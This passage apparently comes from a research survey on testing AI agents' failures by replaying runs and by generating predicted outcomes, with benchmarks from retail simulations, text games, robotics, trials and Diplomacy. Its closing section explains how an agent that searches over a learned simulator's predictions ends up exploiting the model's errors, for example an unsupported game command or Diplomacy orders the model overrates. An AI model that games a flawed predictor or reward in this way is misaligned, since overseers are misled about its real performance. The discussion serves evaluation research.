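*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) combines execution with prediction. For each step of a failed run, the system prompts a language model for three small corrections, then works out what would have followed from each. If at least one correction turns the failure into a success, the system labels the step as responsible and keeps the successful correction that changes the least text.

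When the system can run the rest of the task, it does. Otherwise, a language model predicts the outcome. The repair rates on four sets of tasks were:

| Benchmark | Task | Failed runs | Repaired | How the system judged a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 330 | 52.4% | Mostly described as prediction |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 488 | 41.2% | Running the program's tests |
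| SealQA Hard | Questions that need web searches | 146 | 21.9% | Prediction |
| MedBrowseComp | Medical questions that need web searches | 335 | 44.5% | Prediction |

The paper is inconsistent about GSM8K. Several passages describe prediction, but one describes execution.

Where the system relies on prediction, a repair counts as successful if a model concluded that it would work, so these percentages don't measure how accurate the predictions are. An overly optimistic model would produce a higher repair rate. To measure accuracy, the researchers would have had to run the same corrections and compare the results with the predictions.

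The paper's other checks don't fill this gap. It reports a "precision" of 68% to 84%, defined as the share of blamed steps for which some correction turns failure into success. But the system blames a step only when it has found such a correction, so the check is circular and the figure should be 100% by definition.

Bonagiri and colleagues also reviewed 30 repairs by hand on each of the two web-search benchmarks. Leaving out unclear cases, they agreed with the language-model grader on 91% of repairs on one benchmark and 86% on the other. This is useful evidence about the grader, but it doesn't show that a real search would have returned the model-generated results.

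The model that wrote the corrections could also see the right answer, though it was told not to use it directly. When the researchers removed the answer, the share of corrections that succeeded fell from 63% to 41% on SealQA Hard and from 65% to 59% on MedBrowseComp. Some of the successful corrections on these tasks therefore seem to have depended on knowing the answer.

The programming tasks are the clearest case because the system ran the repaired programs, but even there, a successful repair doesn't prove the diagnosis was correct. A simpler method, in which a model criticises and rewrites its whole program, repaired 80% of its own failures without identifying a responsible step. A system that tries three corrections at every step also has many chances to succeed by luck.

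### A repair compared with a placebo

ReplayRCA, a benchmark by Canale and Soulis, is designed to remove that luck. Its failures come from a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. In the part of the benchmark on completed runs, a language model is given the whole log of a failed run and told that the run failed, but not why. It must then choose one step and one replacement action.

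The benchmark rebuilds the situation before that step by repeating all the earlier actions and checking that every response from the simulated systems matches the original byte for byte. It then carries out the replacement action, and the original agent continues by itself. The model that chose the replacement can't send the agent advice, because the benchmark discards or shortens any free text in the action.

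The agent continues five times from the replacement and five times from a placebo, in which it repeats its own original action at the same step. The score is the difference:

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The placebo matters because agents often recover by themselves. When the researchers repeated the original action at randomly chosen steps, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Without a placebo, they could have credited those successes to a model that had diagnosed nothing.

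Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures, chosen because the agents kept repeating them on fresh attempts. The failures averaged 66 steps. Scores ranged from +32.3 to +51.3 percentage points, with Grok 4.7 scoring highest. The ranking means little, because with only 62 failures, no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. There is stronger evidence that current models can repair about half of such failures with a single action, though it comes from one simulated business and mostly from one agent.

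Guessing by position also earns less credit on the benchmark. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from +45.2 to +28.1 when it had to change the last step every time.

### Why an effective repair may not be the cause

In one failed run of 44 steps, an agent worked out a customer's compensation for late deliveries, but its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models replaced the email at step 43, after which the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five after the placebo. Two other models had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five attempts, compared with none after the placebo. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and the agent then failed all five attempts, compared with three successes after the placebo.

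This failure had at least two steps where a change helped. Canale and Soulis give a simpler example, in which an agent skips the company's refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either reading the policy at step 5 or entering the right amount at step 40 would fix the failure. The benchmark accepts both, but someone looking for the origin of the mistake would accept only the first. Canale and Soulis say that their score measures effective repair, not root cause.

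In the shop example, too, a call to the engineer at step 12 might have saved the orders even if the restart at step 30 lost them. The successful repair shows that the agent missed an opportunity at step 12. Whether that makes the agent responsible depends on whether it was supposed to call, which is again the question of the default action. A model free to choose the best replacement it can generate will find missed opportunities in many runs, including ones where the agent did everything its instructions required.

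Five of the failures stayed unrepaired in every attempt by every model. Canale and Soulis explain that some failures combine several independent mistakes, so correcting any one of them isn't enough. Each mistake may still have contributed to the failure.

The diagnosis of a single case is also unstable. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed every failure a second time, it chose the same step 74% of the time. That may be good enough for comparing models over many failures, but it is less reassuring for someone deciding whether one particular step caused a customer to lose her order.

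### When a restored state is not quite the same

Executed counterfactuals also depend on restoring the right state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should run the agent again without it. They also want researchers to publish a replay certificate, the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run. They found several methods that execute changes, including those of Shah and of Bonagiri and colleagues, but none reported such a certificate.

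Their own test used a simulated environment in which tools fail at random. They saved its state at 24 points and compared the saved copies by their hashes, short codes computed from the data that are identical when the data are identical. A fixed script replaced the agent, so any difference had to come from the environment.

The restored copies differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. These differences did not show up in the copies' hashes, which were identical, or in repeated runs, where all five copies from each point behaved alike in all 24 cases.

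The saved data did not include the run's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls would fail. The original run had already used some of those numbers when the researchers saved its state, but the copies all started the sequence from the beginning, so they agreed with one another and were all wrong. Once the researchers also saved and restored the position, none of the 24 copies differed from the original run.

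The final grade was the same in every case, because the script retried each failed call until it worked. An engineer who checked only whether the task succeeded would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would change how a real language-model agent behaves. Such an agent might react to a failed call by trying something else.

How exact a replay must be depends on the question. Restored runs only have to fail as often as real ones to estimate the average effect of a restart, but they need the same random events as the original night to show what a restart caused on that night. Reproducing those events is harder when a company runs the agent's language model on someone else's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to one such service, and the answers never matched in four comparisons. On a system they controlled,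 the answers matched in all 34 repeated calls. ReplayRCA's simulated office contains no random events, but the agent's own choices still vary, so each test uses five continuations.

Logs of real agents tend to omit more than one number needed for replay. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tried to replay 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With settings reconstructed from the records, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, databases and final verdict. When the researchers also reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 matched. Most of the difference came from harmless text, such as the expiry time of a login token. On databases and verdict alone, 66 runs matched without the resets and 70 with them.

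A few differences were more serious, including one that no check detected. In that run, the agent had logged in 20 times. One reconstruction produced 20 different login tokens, and the other produced the same token each time. When the researchers logged out and then tried to edit a playlist with the first token, the edit worked in one reconstruction and failed in the other. An engineer who changed a step and continued from there could have reached opposite conclusions from the two reconstructions.

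### What replay cannot restore

In ReplayRCA's simulated office, refunds and emails count as irreversible, but the researchers can undo them because the whole office is a data structure on a computer. At a real company like the shop, restoring the servers won't unsend an email or bring back money the agent has sent to a customer's bank, and running the agent again with its real tools might send the money twice.

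A replay also can't return people to their earlier state. A customer who has read an email about a lost order may have already cancelled it, complained or bought from another shop. The engineer on duty now knows what happened that night. Outside services change too. A supplier updates its prices, a website removes a page, or a company replaces the language model the agent was using. Liu and Li point out that a text log is not enough in such cases, and that a faithful comparison needs saved environments and random seeds.

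The shop could prepare for some of this by saving the state of its systems before every risky action and recording its random numbers and every reply from an outside service. But the recorded replies cover only the requests that the agent actually made. If the changed agent asks a supplier about a different product, the shop has no recorded reply to give it.

Engineers often replace the bank or the supplier with a mock, a simple program that imitates it, so they can run the agent safely. The result is only partly an executed counterfactual, because the agent really makes its choices but the bank's responses are whatever the mock's programmer expected. A mock that approves every payment can't show what would have happened if the bank had flagged one as fraud.

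For the database restart, the shop could restore a copy of the server, replay the recorded traffic up to the restart, and see how the database would have behaved if it had kept running. It could also run the agent many times from the same point to see how often the agent would have called an engineer. But customers who saw an error page that night might have bought something if the page had loaded, and no saved copy records what they would have done. A generated counterfactual may be the only kind available for their decisions, and the shop should label it as a prediction so that nobody mistakes it for a test the engineers ran.

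## How generated outcomes compare with executed ones

Engineers can test a model's predictions wherever they can also carry out the action. The shop could have a model predict what a command would do to a test server, then run the command and compare. Researchers have made this comparison for text games, programs, software tools, robots and randomised trials. Most of their tests concern intervention, where the model predicts what an action would do in a given situation. Only a few concern counterfactuals, where the model also has to use an outcome that has already occurred.

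### An agent that imagines its own actions

Before acting, some language-model agents write a prediction of what each available action will do, use these predictions to help score the actions, and take the highest-scoring one. WebDreamer, which works this way, raised an agent's success rate on web tasks from 26% to 37%. Developers credited such gains to what the model had learned about its environment.

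Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, checked whether the predictions were right and whether they helped. They used ALFWorld, a text game in which the player finds, heats, cleans and moves household objects. At each of 1,590 decisions, an agent had four actions to choose from. One of them was impossible, such as taking an object from a shelf the agent had already left. A planning program worked out which action was best. Three open models then scored the actions several times, with a different kind of note attached each time:

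| Note attached to each action | Llama-8B, right choices | Qwen-27B, right choices | Gemma-31B, right choices | Qwen-27B, whole games solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 81.3% |
| The purpose of the action | 69.6% | 86.4% | 87.0% | 86.6% |
| What the agent last saw at that place | 64.3% | 85.3% | 84.8% | 87.3% |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% | 90.3% |
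| The model's simulations, swapped between actions | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% | 76.1% |
| The true result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% | 88.8% |

For single decisions, notes giving the true result raised the models' accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, while notes giving the models' own simulations changed it by at most 1.2 points. Accuracy fell when the notes described the wrong action, so the models were clearly using the notes.

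Llama-8B's simulations were often wrong. It reported 86% of the impossible actions as carried out. In one case, the agent was standing at a bin that held the CD it needed, and the right move was to take the CD. Llama-8B instead simulated going to the bin where the agent already stood. The game would have responded "Nothing happens," but the model described the agent arriving and finding the CD, and gave this move the highest score.

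The two larger models reported only 25% and 27% of the impossible actions as carried out, but their better simulations didn't help either. They predicted the failure in over 80% of the cases where they would have ranked the impossible action last without a simulation, but in only 62% of the remaining cases. Because the same model writes the simulation and scores the action, the simulation mostly repeats information the model already had. But simulations by Qwen-27B raised Llama-8B's accuracy by 5 points because they contained information that Llama-8B lacked.

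No model could determine what was inside a cupboard it hadn't opened. When the best action was to look somewhere new, the true result raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points, while the models' own simulations raised it by at most 2.

All of these predictions concern intervention, and the models never had to reason back from an outcome. Because the game has no random events, Chen and Chen could replay it up to each decision and execute every option.

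### Why wrong simulations still helped over whole games

Over 134 complete games, Qwen-27B solved 90.3% with its own simulations and 81.3% without them, a difference of about 12 games. It did no better when given the true result of every action, even though most of what it simulated was false. When it predicted that an object would be in a place it hadn't visited and then went there, the object was there only 32% of the time.

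Chen and Chen attribute the gain to memory. As a game goes on, the agent's record of what it has seen grows long. An action such as "go to shelf 3" doesn't show that the agent has already found shelf 3 empty, and without notes the agent often searched the same shelves twice. A simulation of going back to the shelf repeats what the agent saw there when it needs that information. With simulations, the share of moves that returned to a place the agent had already visited fell from 39% to 32%, and the average game shortened from 17.3 steps to 13.7. A note that repeated the agent's last observation of a place, without predicting anything, produced two thirds of the gain.

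The guesses about new places also helped somewhat. The agent succeeded 32% of the time with them, twice its 16% rate without notes, because the model predicts reasonably well where people keep things.

The result for Gemma-31B is weaker. Its success rate was 77.6% when it took its first choice of action without scoring any options. Scoring without simulations lowered the rate to 70.9%, and adding simulations recovered most of that loss, bringing it to 76.9%.

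Imagining outcomes can make an agent more successful even if it isn't good at predicting them. If the shop's agent wrote a forecast before every command, it might lose fewer orders, but the forecasts still wouldn't be evidence of what a restart had caused.

An agent can also fail to benefit from accurate forecasts. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let agents test actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting. Most of the models did worse on average with this option than without it, except those in the GPT-5 family. Some agents rarely used the copy, and others misread its results. Chen and Chen's agents did not have to decide whether to look up a result, because every action came with its result attached.

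### Predicting what a program will do

Programs are a favourable case for prediction because their text specifies the whole action. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on about 500,000 logged runs of machine-learning programs that AI agents had written. Given a new program and a description of its data, the model predicts what the program will print, including error messages and test scores.

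The prediction matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, according to a language-model judge that agreed with human labels 96.7% of the time. The best general-purpose model that Ko and colleagues tested reached 41.1%. These are again predictions about intervention. A program's author has few ways to influence the result except through the code, so a confounder is unlikely.

Accuracy depended on how much of the outcome could be determined from the code. The model identified every syntax error, although these made up only 8% of the crashes in its training data. It did worst on programs that ran out of time, matching 46.1% of them, because it had to estimate running time from the size of the data and the model being trained.

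All 17 tasks in the main test also appeared in the training data, though the programs were new. On three tasks left out of training, the match rate fell to 53.3%. Familiarity with a task can also make predictions look better than they are. Always guessing a task's typical score came within 5% of the real score in 55% of cases, compared with 78% for the trained model.

The model also estimates its confidence in each prediction, and its predictions were more accurate when its confidence was higher. Ko and colleagues used these estimates to decide which programs an agent should run. Skipping runs whose results the model predicted confidently cut execution time by 30% to 40%, with little change in the quality of the agent's work. The agent still had to run any program with a new best predicted score, so a prediction alone could never determine the final submission. An investigator at the shop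 could likewise use a model to choose which of 40 steps to replay first.

### Simulated tools that say yes

An agent's tools are harder to predict than a self-contained program, because their responses depend on files, accounts and web pages that the predicting model may never have seen. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents language models trained to imitate seven kinds of environment, including command lines, phones and search engines. Its benchmark uses 2,170 moments from real agent runs. At each one, a simulator predicts the environment's next response, and a judge model compares the prediction with the real response on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality.

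The largest Qwen-AgentWorld model scored highest, at 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The Qwen model scored 68.5 on software engineering but only 37.8 on web search, which was still the best search score of any model. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five dimensions.

Three judge models ranked the simulators in nearly the same order but gave quite different scores, so a score of 58.7 doesn't mean that 58.7% of the responses were right. The judges also require the result of a calculation to match exactly, while a file or software version that was there before the run only has to be plausible. This is reasonable because the simulator has no information about which version a machine has installed, but an outage may have happened because of that version.

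Every test case is an action that an agent took, so strictly speaking the benchmark measures conditioning. The scores should also apply to intervention, because the agents chose their actions based on much the same text that the simulator receives. The scores are weaker evidence about actions that capable agents rarely choose, such as the alternatives an investigator might want to try.

A simulator can be useful without being accurate, as the household simulations also show. The Qwen researchers trained a search agent entirely on invented web pages about fictional worlds, and its score on a real web-search test rose from 34.0 to 50.3. A similar agent trained on a live search engine reached 45.6 in the same comparison.

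The problem with inaccurate simulators becomes clear over a whole run. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, had an agent play ALFWorld and SciWorld, a similar game set in a science laboratory, against a language model that made up the game's responses. They then replayed the agent's commands in the real game:

| Game and simulator | Success in the real game | Success in the simulation | Success when replayed for real |
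|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompted model | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, prompted model | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

With the prompted model as the simulator, the agent succeeded in almost every household task, but replaying the commands from those runs in the real game almost never completed the task. In one example, the agent typed a "put" command that the game doesn't support. The simulator described the object as placed and kept treating it as placed until the end of the run. One such mistake could make many runs fail in the real game, since most of its tasks involve putting something somewhere. The replay is also a strict test, because the agent couldn't respond to the real game's error message by trying another command.

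Long and colleagues' system, Trace2Env, extracts rules and examples from recorded runs (40 for ALFWorld) and keeps a list of what has changed during the current game. It produced fewer simulated successes than the prompted model, but those successes were much more likely to be real.

The same problem arises when someone uses a model to test repairs to a failed run, as CausalFlow did for repairs it couldn't execute. A model that predicts success for impossible commands will also predict success for many repairs that would never have worked.

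### Robots in generated video

Some of the closest agreement between predicted and real results comes from robotics. Researchers use video world models to compare robot control programs, called policies, without running thousands of physical trials. They start the model from a real camera image, have it generate video of what the robot would do, and count how often the robot completes the task in the video.

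*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a test of six policies in the same 90 sessions. The world model generated a video from the first image of each session and the actions the policy had taken, and GPT-5 judged whether the video showed a success. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relationship.

In *ProWorld* (2026), the policy reacts to the generated images instead of repeating recorded actions. The correlation between generated and real outcomes was 0.95 across three policies and four tasks. *PlayWorld* (2026) compared 20 real trials with 50 generated ones for each policy and found a correlation of 0.88. Its model also predicted roughly how often each type of failure would occur, which is useful to an engineer fixing the robot.

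Predicted success rates can correlate perfectly with real ones and still be wrong, for example if a model adds 20 percentage points to every policy's rate. Both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier for the robot than they really were, although that comparison included only five real trials for each task and policy.

*DreamTrue* (2026) traces the excess to failed grasps that the video model shows as completed. According to the trend line for the older models it tested, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time would appear to succeed about 27% of the time. DreamTrue adds a stage of counterfactual training and had an average error of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the baseline. However, the "real" results in this test came from a physics simulator.

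Video models can also rank policies wrongly when they generate video in very few refinement steps. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models using only two steps ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on real robots. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that an earlier video model preserved the ranking of policies but did not reliably show realistic contact with objects. A survey, *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), similarly concludes that predicted success rates don't always match real ones but are valuable for ranking policies.

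These studies all test predictions about interventions, mostly by comparing averages. Suppose a robot succeeds in 45 of 90 sessions and the model also predicts 45 successes. The model could have been right about all 90 sessions or none of them. An accurate average may be enough for an engineer choosing between two policies, but someone who wants to know whether a particular movement broke a glass needs a model that is right about individual sessions.

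### People in randomised trials

Randomised trials are a good test of predictions about people because they measure an intervention's true average effect, apart from chance error. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) used field experiments, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden, that encouraged people to get vaccinated against COVID-19. It used language models to simulate the participants and compared the simulated results with the real ones.

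Standard models and models with extra training on a broader collection of data were wrong about vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and their predicted treatment effects varied erratically in size and direction. Models trained on pilot data from the trial itself did better in some respects. In Sweden, where participants had answered questions about their attitudes to vaccination, these models could predict individual decisions and made the trial's estimates up to 15% more precise. A simple logistic regression on the same answers did about as well. The study concludes that such models can reproduce outcomes without learning how interventions change them.

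Predicting what people will do is easily confused with predicting what an intervention would change. For example, someone who knows that hesitant people rarely get vaccinated can predict many individual decisions correctly without knowing whether a leaflet or a payment would change anyone's mind.

Models have been more helpful in a smaller role, where the trial measures the effect and the model only makes the measurement more precise. Suppose the shop randomises restarts and, before each one, has a model read the logs and estimate the chance p of losing orders. It can then calculate:

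effect = average of (Y − p) with a restart − average of (Y − p) without a restart

Y is 1 if the shop loses orders and 0 otherwise. If the model predicts bad nights well, subtracting its prediction, p, from Y removes much of the variation between nights, so the shop needs fewer trials. If every prediction is 30 points too high, the error cancels out because it is the same in both groups. Even useless predictions don't bias the result, though they can make it less precise.

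*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) applies this idea to a trial of whether open access increases how often a scientific paper is cited. A language model predicted from the abstracts which papers would be cited, and its predictions were informative. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) goes further by having a model predict each participant's outcomes under the different treatments. It warns that these predictions can be imprecise and biased, so its method uses them to assist the trial, not to replace it.

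### Reasoning back from an outcome

None of the tests so far required abduction, which means inferring the hidden conditions from what actually happened. *Executable Counterfactuals* isolates this step with short programs. In a similar puzzle, a program draws a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8 and receives an input x. If x is above 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5 and x × r otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. The program received 20 and returned 23. What would it have returned for 10?

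The only value of r that gives 23 is 3, so the answer is 3 − 10 = −7. In the easier version, the model is given r = 3 and only has to run the program with a new input. That version tests intervention and the harder one tests a counterfactual, so the difference in accuracy shows how much trouble the model has with abduction.

Accuracy dropped by 25% to 40% for strong models of 2025, but the difficulty varied a great deal with the type of program. Some puzzles have several right answers because more than one hidden number fits the observation. These are the shares of counterfactual puzzles for which a model found exactly the right set of answers:

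| Type of program | o4-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Short, with simple conditions | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| Longer, with nested conditions | 90.2% | 59.0% |
| Several hidden numbers | 42.3% | 58.8% |
| Loops | 74.4% | 46.9% |

Larger versions of the Qwen2.5 model calculated more accurately but weren't consistently better at following the three steps of abduction, action and prediction. Training on the puzzles helped more. A small model trained with reinforcement learning on short programs doubled its score on programs with several hidden numbers, from 17.9% to 36.3%, even though it hadn't trained on that type.

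*Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) uses code puzzles that explicitly require the same three steps. *The Path Not Taken* (2026) tests whether models can both predict what a program does with an input and change the input so that the program takes a different path. Many models could do only one of the two. However, its puzzles are counterfactual in a looser sense, since they don't involve working out hidden conditions from a result.

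The best current models are much stronger at mathematics and code than o4-mini, so they can probably solve most puzzles of the 2025 type. That would be progress, but these puzzles give the model the complete mechanism, so it only has to calculate. After an outage, nobody has a complete program for how customers and failing disks behave.

The mobile-network experiment by Farzaneh and colleagues tested abduction in conditions closer to an outage, using an emulator they could rerun to check the answers. Such tests are harder to set up for generated video, and a model can more easily appear to pass them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that two convincing videos of different actions may also differ in their hidden background conditions. It describes a model's output as "conditional generation with causal language attached" if the model doesn't infer those conditions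 from the actual episode.

### Loans that nobody made

Some predictions can't be compared with a real outcome because nobody tried the alternative. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, Yang (2024) asked GPT-3.5 how loans from the lending platform LendingClub would have turned out at different interest rates. The prompt contained the loan's details, its actual outcome at the original rate and a statistical model's prediction for the new rate.

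Yang could test only predictions of how loans turned out at their original interest rates. With the best prompt, GPT-3.5 explained 2.8% of the variation in returns, compared with 3.5% for a standard machine-learning method. Lenders charge risky borrowers more, so a model could predict returns very well from the rates lenders actually charged and still be wrong about what changing a rate would do.

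Borrowers actually defaulted on 12.3% of the loans. With the new rates, which were 0.2 percentage points lower on average, the statistical model predicted defaults on 6.2% and GPT-3.5 on 9.7%. Yang considers a fall to 6.2% implausibly large and takes GPT-3.5's higher figure as a sign that it can correct the statistical model's mistakes. But the prompt included both the actual outcome and the statistical model's prediction, so the 9.7% could also come from simply blending the two.

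Yang acknowledges that nobody can test the counterfactuals directly, and instead checks them against two rules. A borrower who defaulted should still default if the interest rate were higher, and a borrower who repaid should still repay if it were lower. GPT-3.5's counterfactuals satisfied the first rule in 85.3% of cases and the second in 99.6%. In a smaller sample, GPT-4o's counterfactuals always satisfied both.

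These checks can expose a bad model, but passing them doesn't show that a model is good. A program that always predicts the actual outcome follows both rules, yet it implies that interest rates never affect repayment. The rules also allow very different predictions. In Yang's example, a borrower repaid a loan in 36 months at 14.99% interest. At 13.08%, the statistical model predicted repayment in 8 months and GPT-3.5 predicted 22. Both predictions obey the rule, and nobody can find out which is closer to what would have happened.

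LendingClub could have learned more by randomly varying the interest rate on some new loans. It could then have measured the average effect of a lower rate and checked either method against that result.

### Which errors better models are removing

In these studies, the models' most common error is predicting success for an action that fails when executed. This error is especially harmful when assigning blame, because if a model predicts that every alternative would have worked, the agent's actual choice will appear to be at fault after every bad outcome.

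This error is becoming less common. Llama-8B, the smallest and oldest of the three models that Chen and Chen tested, reported 86% of impossible actions as carried out, while the other two reported about a quarter. Telling the models to check first whether an action was possible lowered the rates to 32% for Llama-8B, 11% for Qwen-27B and 3% for Gemma-31B, though Llama-8B then also rejected a quarter of the actions that would have worked. But the success rate that fell from 97% to 3% on replay came from a prompted model in 2026, so general ability doesn't prevent false outcomes when a model has the rules of its environment wrong.

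Generated outcomes are also less reliable for unfamiliar actions. MLE-World's predictions got worse when the task was new or when the code didn't reveal the answer. Rarity alone doesn't seem to be the problem, since MLE-World caught every syntax error despite seeing relatively few. More records of the right kind help with new tasks, but they won't help if the model's input omits the decisive fact, as the shop's logs omitted the server's condition.

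General progress in language models has improved their simulation of tools surprisingly little. Better reasoning doesn't let a model deduce what a particular web page contained. On the *Qwen-AgentWorld* benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6, slightly below the 57.8 of the older Opus 4.6. Long and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on four of the seven environments, where it scored between 0.4 points below and 2.8 points above GPT-5.4. Training specifically on records of how environments respond helped more, raising one Qwen model's score from 47.7 to 56.4.

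Errors also build up over long runs. If a model predicts each step correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get every step of a 40-step run right only 45% of the time. Keeping an explicit record of what has changed, as Trace2Env does, evidently slows the buildup, but at least a quarter of its simulated successes in the science laboratory still failed on replay.

Generative models show the least progress in predicting how people react to an intervention. In the vaccination study, from November 2026, the models still couldn't reliably predict whether a campaign would raise or lower vaccination rates. Gui and Toubia had found a similar problem with simulated shoppers in 2023. Better prompts and data from real experiments reduce some errors, but an organisation that already has a suitable experiment needs the simulation less.

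A model's average accuracy can be a poor guide to whether its counterfactuals will lead to the right verdict, because some errors matter more than others. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that plays Pong. The agent scored 21 points in a simulator that stood in for its world model, but only 15 in a "real" version in which the screen sometimes went black. To find out which blackouts mattered, the researchers reran the game with the simulator's version of events at some steps and the "real" version at others, then used Shapley values to divide the lost points among the steps. Only two of the 15 blackouts caused the loss, and their effect appeared more than 50 steps later. The researchers inserted these errors themselves, so the proportion may differ for errors that a trained model makes.

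In the household game, too, the models tended to choose correctly when they correctly predicted whether an action would work. Correctly predicting which objects it would reveal made little or no difference. Similarly, a generated log's realistic appearance or accurate timestamps don't establish whether it is right about the shop's orders. The shop should therefore score a model on the outcome in dispute, with separate scores for nights with and without losses. If orders survive on 95% of nights, a model that always predicts survival will be right 95% of the time but miss every loss.

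## When an agent is rewarded, restrained or blamed on the model's answer

Suppose the shop finds a model whose predictions of lost orders are right on average, and lets its agent use them to choose actions. The predictions for the chosen actions will usually be too optimistic, because the agent picks the action with the lowest predicted loss. That prediction may be lowest because the action is safe or because the model has underestimated its risk.

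### Why the safest-looking action is usually underestimated

Suppose an agent can choose among 100 actions that would all have the same impact, and the model's error for each one is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The errors average out to about zero over all 100 actions, but the agent takes the action with the lowest estimated impact. That estimate is on average about 2.5 standard deviations too low. With 10 actions it is about 1.5 too low, and with a million about 4.9.

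If every action would lose the shop 60 orders and the model is typically off by 20, the best-looking of 100 actions will have a predicted loss of about 10. Choosing it does no extra harm, since all the actions are equally good. But the prediction for the default action still averages 60, because nobody picked that action for its low estimate. Anyone who judges the agent by comparing the two predictions will therefore credit it with saving 50 orders when it saved none.

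If the actions' true impacts differ, choosing by the estimates helps, but less than it seems to. When the true impacts vary as much as the errors do, the best-looking of 100 actions appears about 3.5 standard deviations better than average but is actually about 1.8 better.

An error that affects every action equally is harmless here, because it doesn't change how the actions rank. Rare, large errors are the most dangerous. The simulated household game described earlier accepted a "put" command that the real game doesn't support. Even if such a model were right about nearly everything else, an agent that searches for the highest predicted success would still find that command. If the agent also learns from the predicted result, it will use the command more and more often.

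### Plans that succeeded only inside the model

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as simulators of the board game Diplomacy. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture cities and regions called supply centres. They write their orders in secret and all orders take effect together, so the result of a player's move depends on what the others order. A program that applies the rules can compute the true result of any set of orders, including orders that nobody gave.

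The models predicted the next board either from everyone's orders or from the agent's orders alone. After training on recorded games, Qwen3-8B got the whole board right 65.1% of the time with everyone's orders and 20.8% with only the agent's. Sixteen times as much training data raised the first figure to 93.8% but the second to only 24.4%.

Ni and colleagues then had an agent play ten rounds inside each model from 500 starting positions. They counted a game as a success if the agent finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with. Afterwards they replayed the agent's orders in the real game, against opponents who responded to the real board:

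| Model | Only the agent's orders known: success inside the model | The same plans replayed | Everyone's orders known: success inside the model | The same plans replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on games | 82.8% | 41.2% | 55.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on games | 82.8% | 42.2% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% | 18.2% | 34.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% | 41.0% | 41.4% |

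When the agent played directly in the real game, it succeeded 65.0% of the time. The replayed plans did worse partly because they were fixed lists of orders that couldn't respond to surprises. Even so, when given only the agent's orders, every model greatly overestimated how well the plans would work. GPT-6-Luna scored only 18.2% because it often produced impossible boards, which counted as failures.

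The agent in this test followed a fixed program and did not look for moves that the model overrated. In a further experiment, the agent drew up several sets of orders in each round of movement, had the model predict the board after each set, and played the set with the best prediction. When the only orders given to the model were the agent's, the predicted gain rose with the number of candidate sets, up to 32, but the real gain did not, so the agent was mostly finding orders that the model overrated.

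The model did help when it also had the opponents' actual orders: with ten candidates, a Qwen3-1.7B model trained on 320,000 recorded moves chose almost as well as the rules program. But no player has those orders before moving, just as the shop's agent wouldn't know in advance what every customer, supplier and engineer was about to do.

The same gap distorts comparisons between actions. Ni and colleagues changed the agent's orders in ways that did not affect the next board. Given only the agent's orders, the two Qwen models still predicted a difference in 52% and 60% of these cases. Adding the other players' orders reduced this to 33% and 29%. A model that has to infer the opponents' orders may infer different ones for each alternative and then attribute the resulting difference to the agent.

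Such a model can be useful for training even though it overstates the agent's performance. Ni and colleagues trained a new player on 1,000 successful real games plus 1,000 successful games generated by the model. It succeeded 53.5% of the time, about as often as a player trained on 2,000 real games (54.0%). A player trained on 2,000 generated games succeeded only 47.5% of the time. These results come from one game with fixed computer opponents, and people who adapt to the agent would probably be harder to predict.

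### Checking a tenth of the rewards

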